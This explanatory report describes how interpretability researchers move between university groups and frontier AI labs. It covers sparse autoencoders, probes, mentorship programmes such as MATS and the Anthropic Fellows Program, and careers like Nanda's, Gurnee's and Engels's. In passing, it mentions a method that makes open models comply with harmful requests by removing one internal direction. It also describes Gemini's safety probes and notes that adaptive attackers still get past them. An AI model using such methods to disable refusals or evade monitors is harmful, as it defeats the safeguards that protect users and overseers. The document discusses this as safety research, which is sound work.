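# How researchers move between university interpretability groups and frontier AI labs

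## Interpretability research and the routes between universities and labs

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A language model is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the network predicts text well. Because no engineer chooses those numbers, the people who built a model can inspect every one of them and still not know what they do. Much of the field is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. In its job advertisement *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic compares the work to biology or neuroscience, and also to recovering a program's design from its compiled code.

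University groups and frontier labs do most interpretability research. A university group is a professor's team of doctoral students and postdocs. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; the most important here are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many researchers have worked in both, some at the same time.

People in the field disagree about whether movement between universities and labs is good. Some think lab researchers train newcomers better than universities do, or that safety work only matters once it reaches the models people use. Others value the freedom of a university post, or worry that the labs are emptying the groups that trained their staff. Much of the disagreement depends on two factual questions. The first is whether methods spread through the people who moved or through papers and software available to anyone. The second is whether researchers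 who moved brought their priorities and concern for safety with them or acquired new ones from their new employer.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and each number is the activity of one neuron. Single neurons are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

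Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something, such as a place or a grammatical role. Anthropic's fact sheet for lay readers, *Unlocking AI understanding*, gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds features. Researchers run the main model over a large body of text and record its activity at one point. They then train the SAE to turn each record into a much longer list, in which almost every entry is zero, and to rebuild the record from that list. The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt record and activity in the long list, so the SAE learns to represent each record with a few patterns. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature, and researchers read the passages that activate it to learn what it stands for.

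The two penalties conflict. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes from its interpretability team, include results for a very small model and an SAE with 131,072 possible features. With a light penalty on activity, about 100 features were active at a time, and the rebuilt activity preserved roughly 98% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. A penalty five times as heavy cut the active features to about 20, making the description easier to read, but reduced the share preserved to 91%.

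An SAE may also find patterns that mean something to people but play no part in the model's computation. In the same notes, Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team tested for this by switching off or doubling single features in a small model and comparing the effect on its predictions with that of other disturbances of similar size. The features had more influence than chance would predict, though Lindsey presented the result as preliminary.

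A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together produce a behaviour. For instance, one part might detect that a quotation has opened, and another might use that signal to make a closing quotation mark more likely. Researchers commonly look for circuits by switching off parts of a trained model to see which ones the behaviour depends on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models with most connections fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few links, and then pruned away whatever a given task did not need. What remained was often small enough for a person to follow. The tasks were simple, and in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* OpenAI called the approach a very ambitious bet, with a long way to go before it could explain the company's most powerful models.

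An SAE only describes a model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder shows how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder is a sparse network that researchers train to reproduce a model component's output from its input, using a few active features, like an SAE. Replacing the original components with transcoders lets researchers follow features from layer to layer, which makes circuits much easier to trace.

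### The lab teams and their sizes

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. The company had hired ten people for the team during 2023 and more in early 2024, so unless several had since left, no more than seven of the 17 had been there before 2023. The worldwide figure is less certain than the staff count because Anthropic gave no method for it and did not say whether it included doctoral students working on the subject.

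The team has since grown. Neel Nanda, who now leads the corresponding team at Google DeepMind, was about the fourth person to join Anthropic's. In an interview recorded in July 2025 with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda put its size at "25+ people or something", a loose estimate from a former member who works for a competitor. Anthropic calls the team fast-growing in its job advertisement but gives no number there, and its page about the team had no headcount in November 2026.

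In 2024 Anthropic's group had sub-teams for dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs), circuits, and attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one word to another. It was also starting a working group with the company's pretraining staff to look for model designs that would be easier to interpret. A university group can try such designs on small models, but it has no frontier model to redesign. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the group has shifted from the long project of fully understanding a model's mechanisms to work that should help safety within about 18 months.

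DeepMind's team is smaller. The interviewer in July 2025, Rob Wiblin, thought it had eight people. That December, Smith and seven colleagues (2025) set out the team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, with Nanda's name first, which makes eight signatories. The two figures agree, though a list of authors is not a staff list. The team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability, work judged by measurable progress on a safety task and not by how fully it explains a model. Its leader's mentor profile, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, mentions detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems as examples. (MATS is a programme that pairs junior researchers with AI safety mentors, many of them at labs.)

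The size of OpenAI's team is the hardest to estimate. Its leader is Dan Mossing, a former neuroscientist. In another mentor profile, MATS's *Dan Mossing*, he expresses a preference for simple, practical methods aimed at making models safer. The sparse-model paper of November 2025 has six authors, including Mossing, all affiliated with OpenAI, so at least six people at the company had worked on interpretability by then. The team itself could be smaller, since some co-authors may belong to other teams, or larger, since some members may have been busy with other work. OpenAI was still recruiting in December 2026, when its list of 886 open jobs included one for an interpretability researcher in its alignment group.

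The 2025 figures total about 40 people across the three labs. In the same interview, Wiblin spoke of hundreds of people contributing to the field, which presumably includes students, independent researchers and people who work on it part of the time. No one has a good count of the field's researchers, so any estimate of the percentage who have moved to labs would have little support. Individual moves still matter because the teams are small, and a team of eight loses an eighth of its members when one person leaves.

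### Five routes

The loosest connection is an internship, in which a student works on a project at a lab for a few months and then goes back to the university. The student may later return to the lab as an employee. People can also do internships without first doing a doctorate. Nanda, who has only an undergraduate degree, took a gap year after university, did three AI safety internships at different research organisations, and then accepted an offer from Anthropic.

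A lab may instead hire someone from a postdoc or a doctorate, even an unfinished one. Josh Engels was partway through a PhD in interpretability when Nanda persuaded him to leave a few years early and join the DeepMind team. Anthropic requires only a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, even for a research manager. Counting lab staff with doctorates to measure how many researchers leave universities for labs would therefore miss people like Engels.

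A researcher who leaves a lab for a faculty post takes on supervising students and, usually, finding funding. Because a professor trains several students at a time, one such move can spread lab methods to people who have never worked at a lab.

A researcher with a dual appointment holds a university post and a company post at the same time. This is easy to confuse with looser arrangements, such as a consultancy or a visiting title, in which the researcher has one employer and an agreement with another institution.

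The remaining route is a mentorship programme followed by a doctorate. A junior researcher does a supervised project at a programme such as MATS, often with a mentor who works at a lab, and then enters a university group. A lab can therefore influence what a university studies through a student it has never employed. Other participants go directly from these programmes to labs. Nanda mentored Arthur Conmy through MATS, and by July 2025 Conmy was running a DeepMind team that develops interpretability tools for the company's products.

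Some careers don't fit neatly into any of these routes. Nanda worked at Anthropic and later DeepMind without a doctorate. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership. An acquisition could bring a whole group of researchers into a lab at once.

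### How a move leaves a trace

Most moves become known through documents written for other purposes. Research papers list their authors' affiliations, so two papers by the same person a year apart often show a change of employer. Footnotes add detail about timing, and CVs and personal pages can give dates. Interviews sometimes reveal why a researcher moved.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long review article, has co-authors from most parts of the field. They include Martin Wattenberg from Harvard; David Bau and Eric Todd from Northeastern University; Max Tegmark, Stephen Casper and Eric Michaud from MIT; and researchers from Tel Aviv and Melbourne. Tom McGrath is listed at Goodfire, William Saunders at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Joseph Miller at MATS. According to a footnote, Jeff Wu did his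 work on the paper before joining Anthropic.

That footnote shows that Wu did the work before joining Anthropic. Without it, a reader who saw Wu's name next to Anthropic's would credit the company with the work. But the footnote gives no date or previous employer. The same words could describe a postdoc leaving a university or an engineer leaving a rival company, so the footnote alone is evidence that Wu moved to a lab, but not that Wu came from a university.

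Double affiliations need similar care because both institutions may be universities. Nandi Schoots, for example, appears in the list under both King's College London and Imperial College London, so a search for authors with two institutions would return Schoots as a possible dual appointment.

Records also change between versions. An earlier version of the review lists a contact address for Lee Sharkey at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while the journal version of September 2025 lists a personal one. Bilal Chughtai, the other contact, also gave a personal address, and three months later he was one of the eight people who signed the DeepMind team's statement. The two documents suggest that Chughtai had joined DeepMind by December 2025, but establishing the date would require a third, such as a CV. CVs also have gaps, because people write them for employers and students. Mossing's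 profile mentions only that he worked as a neuroscientist "in a previous life", with no institution or year.

All of these sources over-represent researchers who publish. Anthropic's team used its 2024 notes to publish some minor points that it said it was unlikely ever to write a paper about, but work on a company's products may leave no public trace. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that getting a safety technique into a deployed model depends on its cost, its side effects for ordinary users and how much shared code it disturbs. A researcher who spends two years on such problems may appear from the publication record to have stopped doing research.

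Reasons for moving are even harder to establish. A new affiliation doesn't show whether a researcher moved to make AI safer, to earn more, to get access to larger models or because a fixed-term contract had ended. First-hand accounts help, but they come from people with a stake in the story. Engels's decision is known only through Nanda, who recruited him and conceded that he was "very biased" about whether it was right. Job titles can also mislead. Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher and took over the team only because its lead stepped down a few months later, but someone who knew only his titles would probably conclude that he had moved to run it.

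Affiliations also don't show moves that never happened, such as when a lab turned down a student or a postdoc declined an offer. Those people would make the best comparison group for studying how moving affects a researcher's work. Without them, it is hard to tell whether someone who changed methods or priorities after joining a lab would have done so anyway.

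## The case for lab mentorship as research training

Some lab researchers think they train newcomers better than most universities do. They argue that they can take on people a doctoral programme would overlook, and that a few months with a good mentor can teach what a student might need years to learn alone. Neel Nanda, the clearest example, learned interpretability at one lab and now teaches it at another. After Cambridge and his internships, he joined Anthropic, where he worked on circuits in language models with Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company. He then became an independent researcher and wrote teaching materials for the field. He was about to join DeepMind when he recorded an interview with the podcast AXRP.

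Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, though he also joked that the most important reason was not having wasted five years on a PhD. He entered a tiny field just as it began to grow, so he became one of its most experienced members within a few years, for reasons that had little to do with ability. The field now has hundreds of people, so newcomers can't repeat that. His career shows that a person can lead a lab team without a doctorate, but it is poor evidence about how other people should train. The people he has mentored, about 60 by MATS's latest count, are better evidence.

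### What a mentor supplies

Nanda's argument depends on how long researchers wait to find out whether they were right. They can tell within minutes or hours whether their code works. A newcomer who has misunderstood a method can usually discover this the same day by reading or asking someone. But it may take weeks to learn whether an experiment tested the right thing, and months to learn whether the project was worth starting. Nanda calls skill at these slower decisions research taste. People working alone acquire it slowly because they finish few projects, whereas an experienced mentor can often judge a plan in minutes. Before each meeting, Nanda advises students to write down what they expect their mentor to say, and then to ask about anything that surprises them. This lets them test their judgement several times a week instead of a few times a year.

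A busy mentor can still be useful for the same reason. Most of the hours in a project go into writing code, which Nanda leaves to the students and often doesn't read. He helps them choose a problem, looks for holes in their results, points them to earlier work and tells them when to give up on an idea.

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, likewise thinks that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship, because mentors know things that are hard to put into words. He also says suitable mentors are scarce and hard to reach. If he is right, the supply of mentors limits how fast the field can grow, and lab researchers who don't take students slow its growth.

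Professors can also have research taste and provide this kind of mentorship. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that differences between individual teams usually matter more than the difference between universities and companies. He warned that famous supervisors are often too busy to teach, and that good researchers aren't necessarily good managers in either setting. He also thinks a doctorate is often better for learning to set a new research agenda, because students have more freedom than most company managers would allow.

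Lab mentors can add knowledge of their employer. DeepMind's safety researchers, for example, know which tests the company's model developers care about, including unpublished ones, and which side effects would rule out a technique. Students who learn this early can choose problems whose solutions a lab might use.

A mentorship doesn't teach everything the labs want. Nanda distinguishes quick experimental coding from working in a codebase shared by hundreds of people, which he thinks is hard to learn outside a large technology company. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers. Someone who spends three months running experiments with one partner probably gets little practice working in a large shared codebase.

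### Nanda's selection process

For the round that began in autumn 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more hours writing a summary. He wanted a clear account of a hypothesis and the evidence for and against it, and he encouraged applicants to use AI tools as they would in real research. He aimed to judge people by a sample of their work rather than their degrees, though he admitted that this was still very noisy.

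About 32 applicants would then enter a paid five-week online phase. They would prepare part-time for the first three weeks, reading papers, attending talks and trying small projects. They would spend the last two weeks working full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and the quality of their sprint projects would largely determine who continued.

About eight people would go on to a 12-week research phase in Berkeley, California. Each pair would meet Nanda for 90 minutes a week and write a paper, and could stay on for another 3 to 12 months. The next round also had a five-week phase for about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). DMANET is a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, so the notice also reached academics outside AI.

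The meetings take up little of Nanda's time. He meets four pairs for 90 minutes each, or six hours a week, which comes to 72 hours over the 12-week research phase. Each pair gets 18 of those hours. If both members of a pair work 40-hour weeks, they put in 960 hours between them, so Nanda's time with them equals about 2% of their own. He told 80,000 Hours that he could manage eight people in one evening a week, but at the time he had about 16 because he was bad at getting earlier participants to move on.

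The training takes 17 weeks rather than 12 when the online phase is included, and about 16 months in all for someone who takes the longest extension. That is still far shorter than a doctorate of four to six years, and the training usually produces one or two papers on problems close to the mentor's interests, so it isn't equivalent to a doctorate.

The process also has drawbacks. Unsuccessful applicants spend about 12 hours each on the task, and people with demanding jobs or children may not have that much time. Nanda designed the task to be worth doing anyway, and some of those he rejected told him they had enjoyed it enough to pursue research.

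About 24 of the 32 people in the online phase don't reach the research phase either. In the previous round, in summer 2025, five such people found other mentors through MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. The two groups may overlap, so between 8 and 15 people got at least one of these benefits. If that round was the same size, they were between a third and nearly two-thirds of those who didn't reach the research phase.

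### Who took part and where they went

Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 people in his four most recent cohorts, as of August 2025:

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning | 9 |
| Undergraduates | 7 |
| Former software engineers | 5 |
| Master's students in machine learning | 3 |
| Independent researchers | 3 |
| Postdocs (one in machine learning, one in neuroscience) | 2 |
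| Quantitative traders | 2 |
| Doctoral student in physics | 1 |
| Former entrepreneur | 1 |

The claim that labs find people whom universities would miss rests mainly on 11 of the 33, who were engineers, traders, independent researchers and an entrepreneur. Some of them could presumably have won a doctoral place had they wanted one. Another 12 were doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdocs, so universities had already found them, though they may have been teaching them different things, or teaching them more slowly, than the labs did. The other ten were undergraduates or master's students, whom a doctoral programme might well have admitted a year or two later.

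The participants also differed in how much they knew about interpretability beforehand. Five of the eight in the summer 2025 cohort had little experience of it. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had written several papers in the field before Nanda mentored them. Engels, a former doctoral student at MIT, now mentors at the programme, as MATS's *Joshua Engels* records.

The research has often been good. By August 2025, Nanda had supervised more than 30 papers through MATS in about three years. In one, participants made openly available models comply with harmful requests by removing a single direction from the models' internal activity. Others wrote the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's better-known work on them. Beginners don't often publish such results within months of starting, at a university or elsewhere.

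Of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored by then, seven (about 14%) did interpretability research at frontier labs, and two more led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some of the others were still in training, and some had gone to organisations he didn't list. Seven is a lot for such a small field. The interpretability teams at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had about 40 people in total in 2025, so if all seven worked on those teams, one mentor had helped train more than a sixth of their members.

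### The Anthropic Fellows Program

When Anthropic announced its fellowship programme, it said that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in AI safety but unsure how to move into it. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and it wanted to do more. The pilot was to take 10 to 15 fellows, mainly mid-career technical professionals, for six months from March 2025. They would work full-time with Anthropic mentors without becoming employees, and the company hoped each would write a paper as first or joint first author.

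The programme has since grown to more than 200 fellows, and placements now last four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. Each fellow receives about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over the placement, which would be a large budget for a student project at many universities.

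Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from their placements and that over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time to work on safety. If the first figure covers all 200 fellows, more than 130 have published. The second is harder to convert to a headcount because it excludes fellows who haven't finished. If all 200 had finished, 35% would be 70.

The first cohort's rates were higher. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an announcement for the 2026 cohorts, over 80% of the first fellows produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic. In a cohort of 10 to 15, 40% is four to six people, so a few decisions could account for the difference in hiring. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. The lower rates therefore don't show that the programme got worse as it expanded.

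Anthropic's 35% and Nanda's 14% measure different outcomes, so the higher figure doesn't show that Anthropic trains people better. Nanda counted interpretability researchers at any frontier lab, while Anthropic counted people who joined Anthropic itself to do any kind of safety work. Anthropic also both trained and hired the people it counted.

### Why success rates don't measure teaching

Both programmes choose people who seem likely to succeed, so many participants would have done well without them. If half of Anthropic's fellows would have published safety research in the same period anyway, the programme raised the publication rate by about 15 percentage points, from 50% to about 65%. Nobody knows the real figure, because nobody has published results for a comparison group.

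The hiring rate is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic selects fellows it thinks are good at research, watches them work for four months and then hires those it likes. A high rate might mean that fellows learn a great deal, or that Anthropic is good at choosing people it will later want to hire.

Nanda could compare the applicants he accepted with those whose sprint projects came just below the cut, checking how many in each group were publishing or working in the field two years later. The comparison would be imperfect because he helps some of the near misses too and each round has only a few, but several rounds together might be informative. MATS as a whole has far more unsuccessful applicants to follow. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to the alumni analysis *Where do MATS alumni go?*

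Without such a test, the main evidence about cause is what participants believe. In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and published the answers in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% said that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is modest evidence, because the figure includes people who answered only "possibly" and the most common publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Only 10% thought that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months.

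The same survey gives some reason to doubt that mentors deserve most of the credit. About 72% of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant portion of its value, but 82% said this of their peers. One respondent was grateful for two months without having to think about food or logistics. MATS now offers a stipend of $19,200, computing worth $24,000 and free housing, so it is hard to separate the effect of an expert's advice from the effects of time, money and peers. A university could provide much of this if it had the funds. However, the mentors who added least were generally those with little time or little mentoring experience, as we would expect if Nanda's argument is right.

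A later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. *Where do MATS alumni go?* treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. Skills came first by only a small margin, and the other three benefits mostly help a person get noticed. A mentor's reference is valuable because an employer who knows the mentor takes less risk. But if the reference only changes which of two equally good candidates gets a job, the field gains little.

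The published totals also don't show how many participants did interpretability. Anthropic lists it as one of several research areas, including security and model welfare, but gives no breakdown. MATS reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but not how many work on interpretability. An earlier notice, *Apply to MATS 9.0*, gave 80% for alumni from before 2025 and counted more than 200 at a group of organisations that includes Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The group also includes a government institute, a policy think tank and several non-profits, so the total can't be used to estimate how many went to labs.

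### Training or recruitment

If the labs' mentors choose the trainees and the labs then hire many of them, critics could object that the training is mainly recruitment. People involved in the programmes sometimes describe them in similar terms. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Kidd, describes MATS as the largest "talent pipeline" of its kind in the world. In 2025 an Anthropic researcher said the Fellows Program and MATS were probably the company's main recruiting pipeline for safety roles.

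In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) listed criticisms of programmes that try to expand AI safety quickly. One was that they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs or training places. Another was that some of the people they attract end up advancing capabilities, making AI systems more powerful instead of safer. Kidd accepted that these concerns were real and important.

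The worry about jobs looks justified if participants expect to join a lab. Nanda takes about eight people every six months, or 16 a year. To hire them all, the three interpretability teams would have had to grow by about 40% a year from their 2025 size, even if they hired no one else. Nanda's stream is also a small part of MATS, which, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, has moved to three cohorts a year. Most participants will need to work elsewhere, and a programme that prepared them only for lab jobs would serve them badly.

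There is less evidence that many alumni move into capabilities work. Only one of the 72 respondents in the 2024 survey described their work that way, and two more alumni gave the same answer after the analysis had closed. A separate count of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, put about 30 of them, or 4.5%, at frontier labs outside the safety teams, but this was a quick estimate that relied on AI tools and a good deal of personal judgement. Both sources treat work on a lab's safety team as safety work, so the low numbers won't reassure critics who think a safety team helps its employer build and sell more powerful models.

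Kidd's main reply is that MATS emphasises "acceleration over conversion". It looks chiefly for people already heading into AI safety and tries to make them good at it sooner, so it shouldn't be luring many people out of unrelated careers. This reasonably answers the charge of recruitment, but it weakens the argument that, without lab mentorship, the participants would all have been lost to the field. If they were going to become safety researchers anyway, the programme mostly saves them time.

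Anthropic answers that, besides the fellows it has hired, it has supported many others to work full-time on safety at other organisations, though it gives no figure. Nanda regards papers as a credential that people can take anywhere, so a participant who finishes a good one can apply to a university or a start-up as easily as to DeepMind. He says that when he wants to hire someone but isn't sure his team is their best option, he tells them so. These answers are plausible, but they come from people who benefit when good trainees join their teams, and an offer from a mentor is hard to turn down.

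The objection would be much weaker if many participants went on to university groups. Some do. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 22% of participants in that year's extension phase were pursuing a PhD in December 2024. If the figure covers the whole cohort of 36, that is eight people. The figure includes anyone who had returned to a doctorate they started before MATS, and there may have been several such people. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 48% of the 63 participants in the preceding programme were already studying for a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree.

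Individual accounts, which MATS published anonymously, are more informative about the order of events. One respondent to the 2024 survey was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that grew out of MATS. Since the survey covered programmes up to summer 2023, this person probably entered Oxford after taking part. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. Both students brought a research problem already under way to their universities. A third respondent was about to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic, citing the chance to contribute directly to alignment work, engineering experience at a frontier lab, and savings.

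## The case for leaving a university to join a lab

The respondent who was about to pause a doctorate for Anthropic gave three reasons, two of which make up much of the case for joining a lab: engineering experience and direct work on alignment. Supporters of such moves argue that interpretability makes AI safer only if it changes the models people use. A model's developer decides what to change, so researchers are most likely to persuade it if they work there, can test their methods on its models and know what it will accept.

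### Four tests for a safety technique

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care about whether a technique solves a problem they think is worth solving, what side effects it has, how much it costs to run and how much work it takes to implement. Side effects include any harm to the model's ordinary performance. A monitor that interrupts people planning cybercrime is little use if it also interrupts many innocent users, and Nanda said papers often don't check for this. Some extra training examples add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but a second large model that reads every query adds a great deal.

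Nanda thinks people often forget how much work it takes to implement a technique. Anthropic once used a sparse autoencoder to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Nanda imagined doing the same in Google's Gemini with a feature for ethical behaviour. This would add very little arithmetic, but someone would have to insert it into a long series of calculations that engineers have carefully tuned for speed. Other teams use the same code and would have to check that the change didn't break anything. A classifier that reads only the model's finished text would meet much less resistance.

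DeepMind's work on cyberattacks shows what it takes to satisfy all four. By July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold, set in DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities, for helping with such attacks. Nanda said this created a lot of interest in having safeguards ready before a model became dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind one such safeguard.

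A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. For each token of a prompt (a word or part of a word), the model computes a list of numbers, x. The simplest probe multiplies each list by a set of learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the company can intervene. The model computes the lists anyway, so the probe adds very little to the running cost.

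Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 each because they are part of a request for help with an attack, and the rest score 0. The average is only 0.005, so the probe would probably miss the request. The team's new design, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead, which would still be 5. The team found that training the older probes on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

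False alarms were a particular problem because people who defend computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. The team gave false alarms the most weight when setting thresholds, and its test data included real user traffic with personal details removed. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts with the least clear-cut probe scores produced a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

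The results informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The probes don't make Gemini secure, because attackers who keep adapting their prompts still succeed about as often as before. Installing the probes was also difficult. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team and manages Nanda, and his colleague Farquhar call probes "quite a complex change in production" in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, because they affect many parts of the company's infrastructure.

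A university group could have designed and tested much of this work on open models, whose internal activity anyone can record. But it could not have checked the false-alarm rate on Gemini's traffic, which Google doesn't share, or changed the code that runs Gemini. The case for joining a lab is therefore strongest for the last stages of a project, when researchers have to get a published method working in a product.

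### Models, computing and influence

Researchers at labs can also study the models their employers sell. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* mentions millions of features that the team found in Sonnet and circuits that it traced in Haiku 3.5, both commercial versions of Claude. An outsider can send prompts to these models and read the answers, but can't record their internal activity.

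Access to computing power is another reason to join a lab, though labs sometimes share what they make with it. To build Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools that includes SAEs and transcoders, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Few university groups could pay for that, but any of them can use the tools, which DeepMind released openly. The tools work on Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters, but not on Gemini.

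Lab researchers may also get more engineering help. DeepMind's safety team has a small group of engineers, led by Vikrant Varma, whose only job is to speed up their colleagues' research. Nanda thinks they have made a big difference, even at a company with mature tools, because a small research team has unusual needs. He said that doctoral students, by contrast, often have a lot of freedom and little support.

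Nanda thinks a company may not adopt a technique that would improve its product unless safety researchers push for it, because companies rarely employ anyone to look for all the opportunities they are missing. He once believed roughly the opposite, by analogy with a stock market in which other traders have already taken every easy profit, but he now considers that view badly wrong. Developers tend to fix the problems they can already see, often in a hurry and usually by adding training examples. Nanda doubts that more examples would fix a model that deceives people, so he wants better methods to be ready before anyone urgently needs them.

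Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is more sceptical. As Rob Wiblin summarised her view for Nanda, many technical people join labs hoping to influence important decisions, but they spend most of their time on research and may lack the skills for internal politics. Nanda saw some truth in this, but replied that most people who make DeepMind safer do so indirectly, by supplying evidence and working code to a few senior colleagues, such as Shah, who deal with the rest of the company. Busy decision-makers find it easier to accept finished code than to assign someone to write it.

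If Nanda is right, researchers who join a lab depend heavily on those senior colleagues. Someone who would be useful at DeepMind might achieve little at a company whose safety leaders had less influence. Nanda thinks many people would have little effect at a lab less interested in safety. He thinks the exceptions are good at working in organisations, making their own opportunities and keeping their own views when everyone around them disagrees.

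### Wes Gurnee: finishing the doctorate first

Wes Gurnee was a doctoral student at MIT's Operations Research Center when he joined MATS in the winter of 2022–23, with Nanda as his mentor. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, the programme took 58 people that winter, for six weeks online and two months in Berkeley. Gurnee worked on finding concepts that a model had stored in superposition.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons, k. With k set to 1, they could look for single neurons that were highly relevant to a feature. By raising k, they could see how widely a model had spread the feature and whether this changed as models got larger. The project drew on Gurnee's training at MIT and Nanda's knowledge of interpretability. Choosing the few most useful variables from a large set is a well-studied problem in operations research, and Gurnee's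 MIT adviser, Dimitris Bertsimas, was a co-author.

After MATS, Gurnee returned to MIT and finished his doctorate. *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, his February 2025 thesis, added three subjects to the work on probes. He compared models trained from different random starting points and found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that closely matching neurons appeared across the models. He found other neurons that tracked where places are and when events happened. He also improved a method for working out the equations that govern a changing system, and used it to study how language models learn such systems from examples in a prompt.

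Gurnee stayed in touch with the MATS community throughout. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him and Nanda as co-authors of the paper on making models comply with harmful requests by removing a single direction from their activations. He also wrote papers with Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an interpretability group at MIT.

Gurnee then joined Anthropic's interpretability team, where he has worked on extracting circuits from frontier models. The argument about access fits his case well. His thesis used only open models, and he would have struggled to do his later work at MIT because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's internals. But he also published regularly in the roughly two years between MATS and the thesis, on subjects varied enough to suggest he had a lot of freedom. His career supports joining a lab after a doctorate better than it supports skipping the doctorate.

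### Josh Engels: leaving early

Josh Engels did his doctoral research in Tegmark's group, where he overlapped with Gurnee. The two wrote a 2025 conference paper with Tegmark and two others about features that a single direction inside a model can't fully represent (ML Anthology, *Tegmark, Max*).

Engels also did a two-week research sprint with Subhash Kantamneni, who was at MIT too, in Nanda's MATS stream. Nanda proposed that they test whether SAEs were useful for building probes. If SAE features are meaningful, a probe built on them might learn from fewer examples or be less affected by mistakes in its training data. Nobody had tested this thoroughly. Anthropic had tried a similar idea, but only on variations of one dataset.

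Subhash and Josh collected more than 60 datasets, on subjects such as spam, hate speech and grammar, and compared SAE probes with the best of five ordinary methods. They reported that the SAE probes did better 27% of the time, and 35% when there were very few training examples. The SAE probes also did better when many of the training labels were wrong. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools.

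Kantamneni and Engels kept testing, and most of the advantage of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes disappeared. Ordinary probes worked just as well even on the examples that had first excited them. An attention probe, which learns which tokens in a passage to concentrate on, removed most of the SAE probes' remaining advantage on longer passages. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark and Nanda, published the fuller study as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In a summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two students called the new results "substantially more negative".

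Before hiring Engels, Nanda had seen him complete a project and help overturn its first conclusion, so he knew more about him than he could have learned from a degree certificate. Persuading Engels to leave MIT also fits Nanda's general view that a doctorate is a place to learn, and that students who find a research job they expect to be better for them have already got what they came for.

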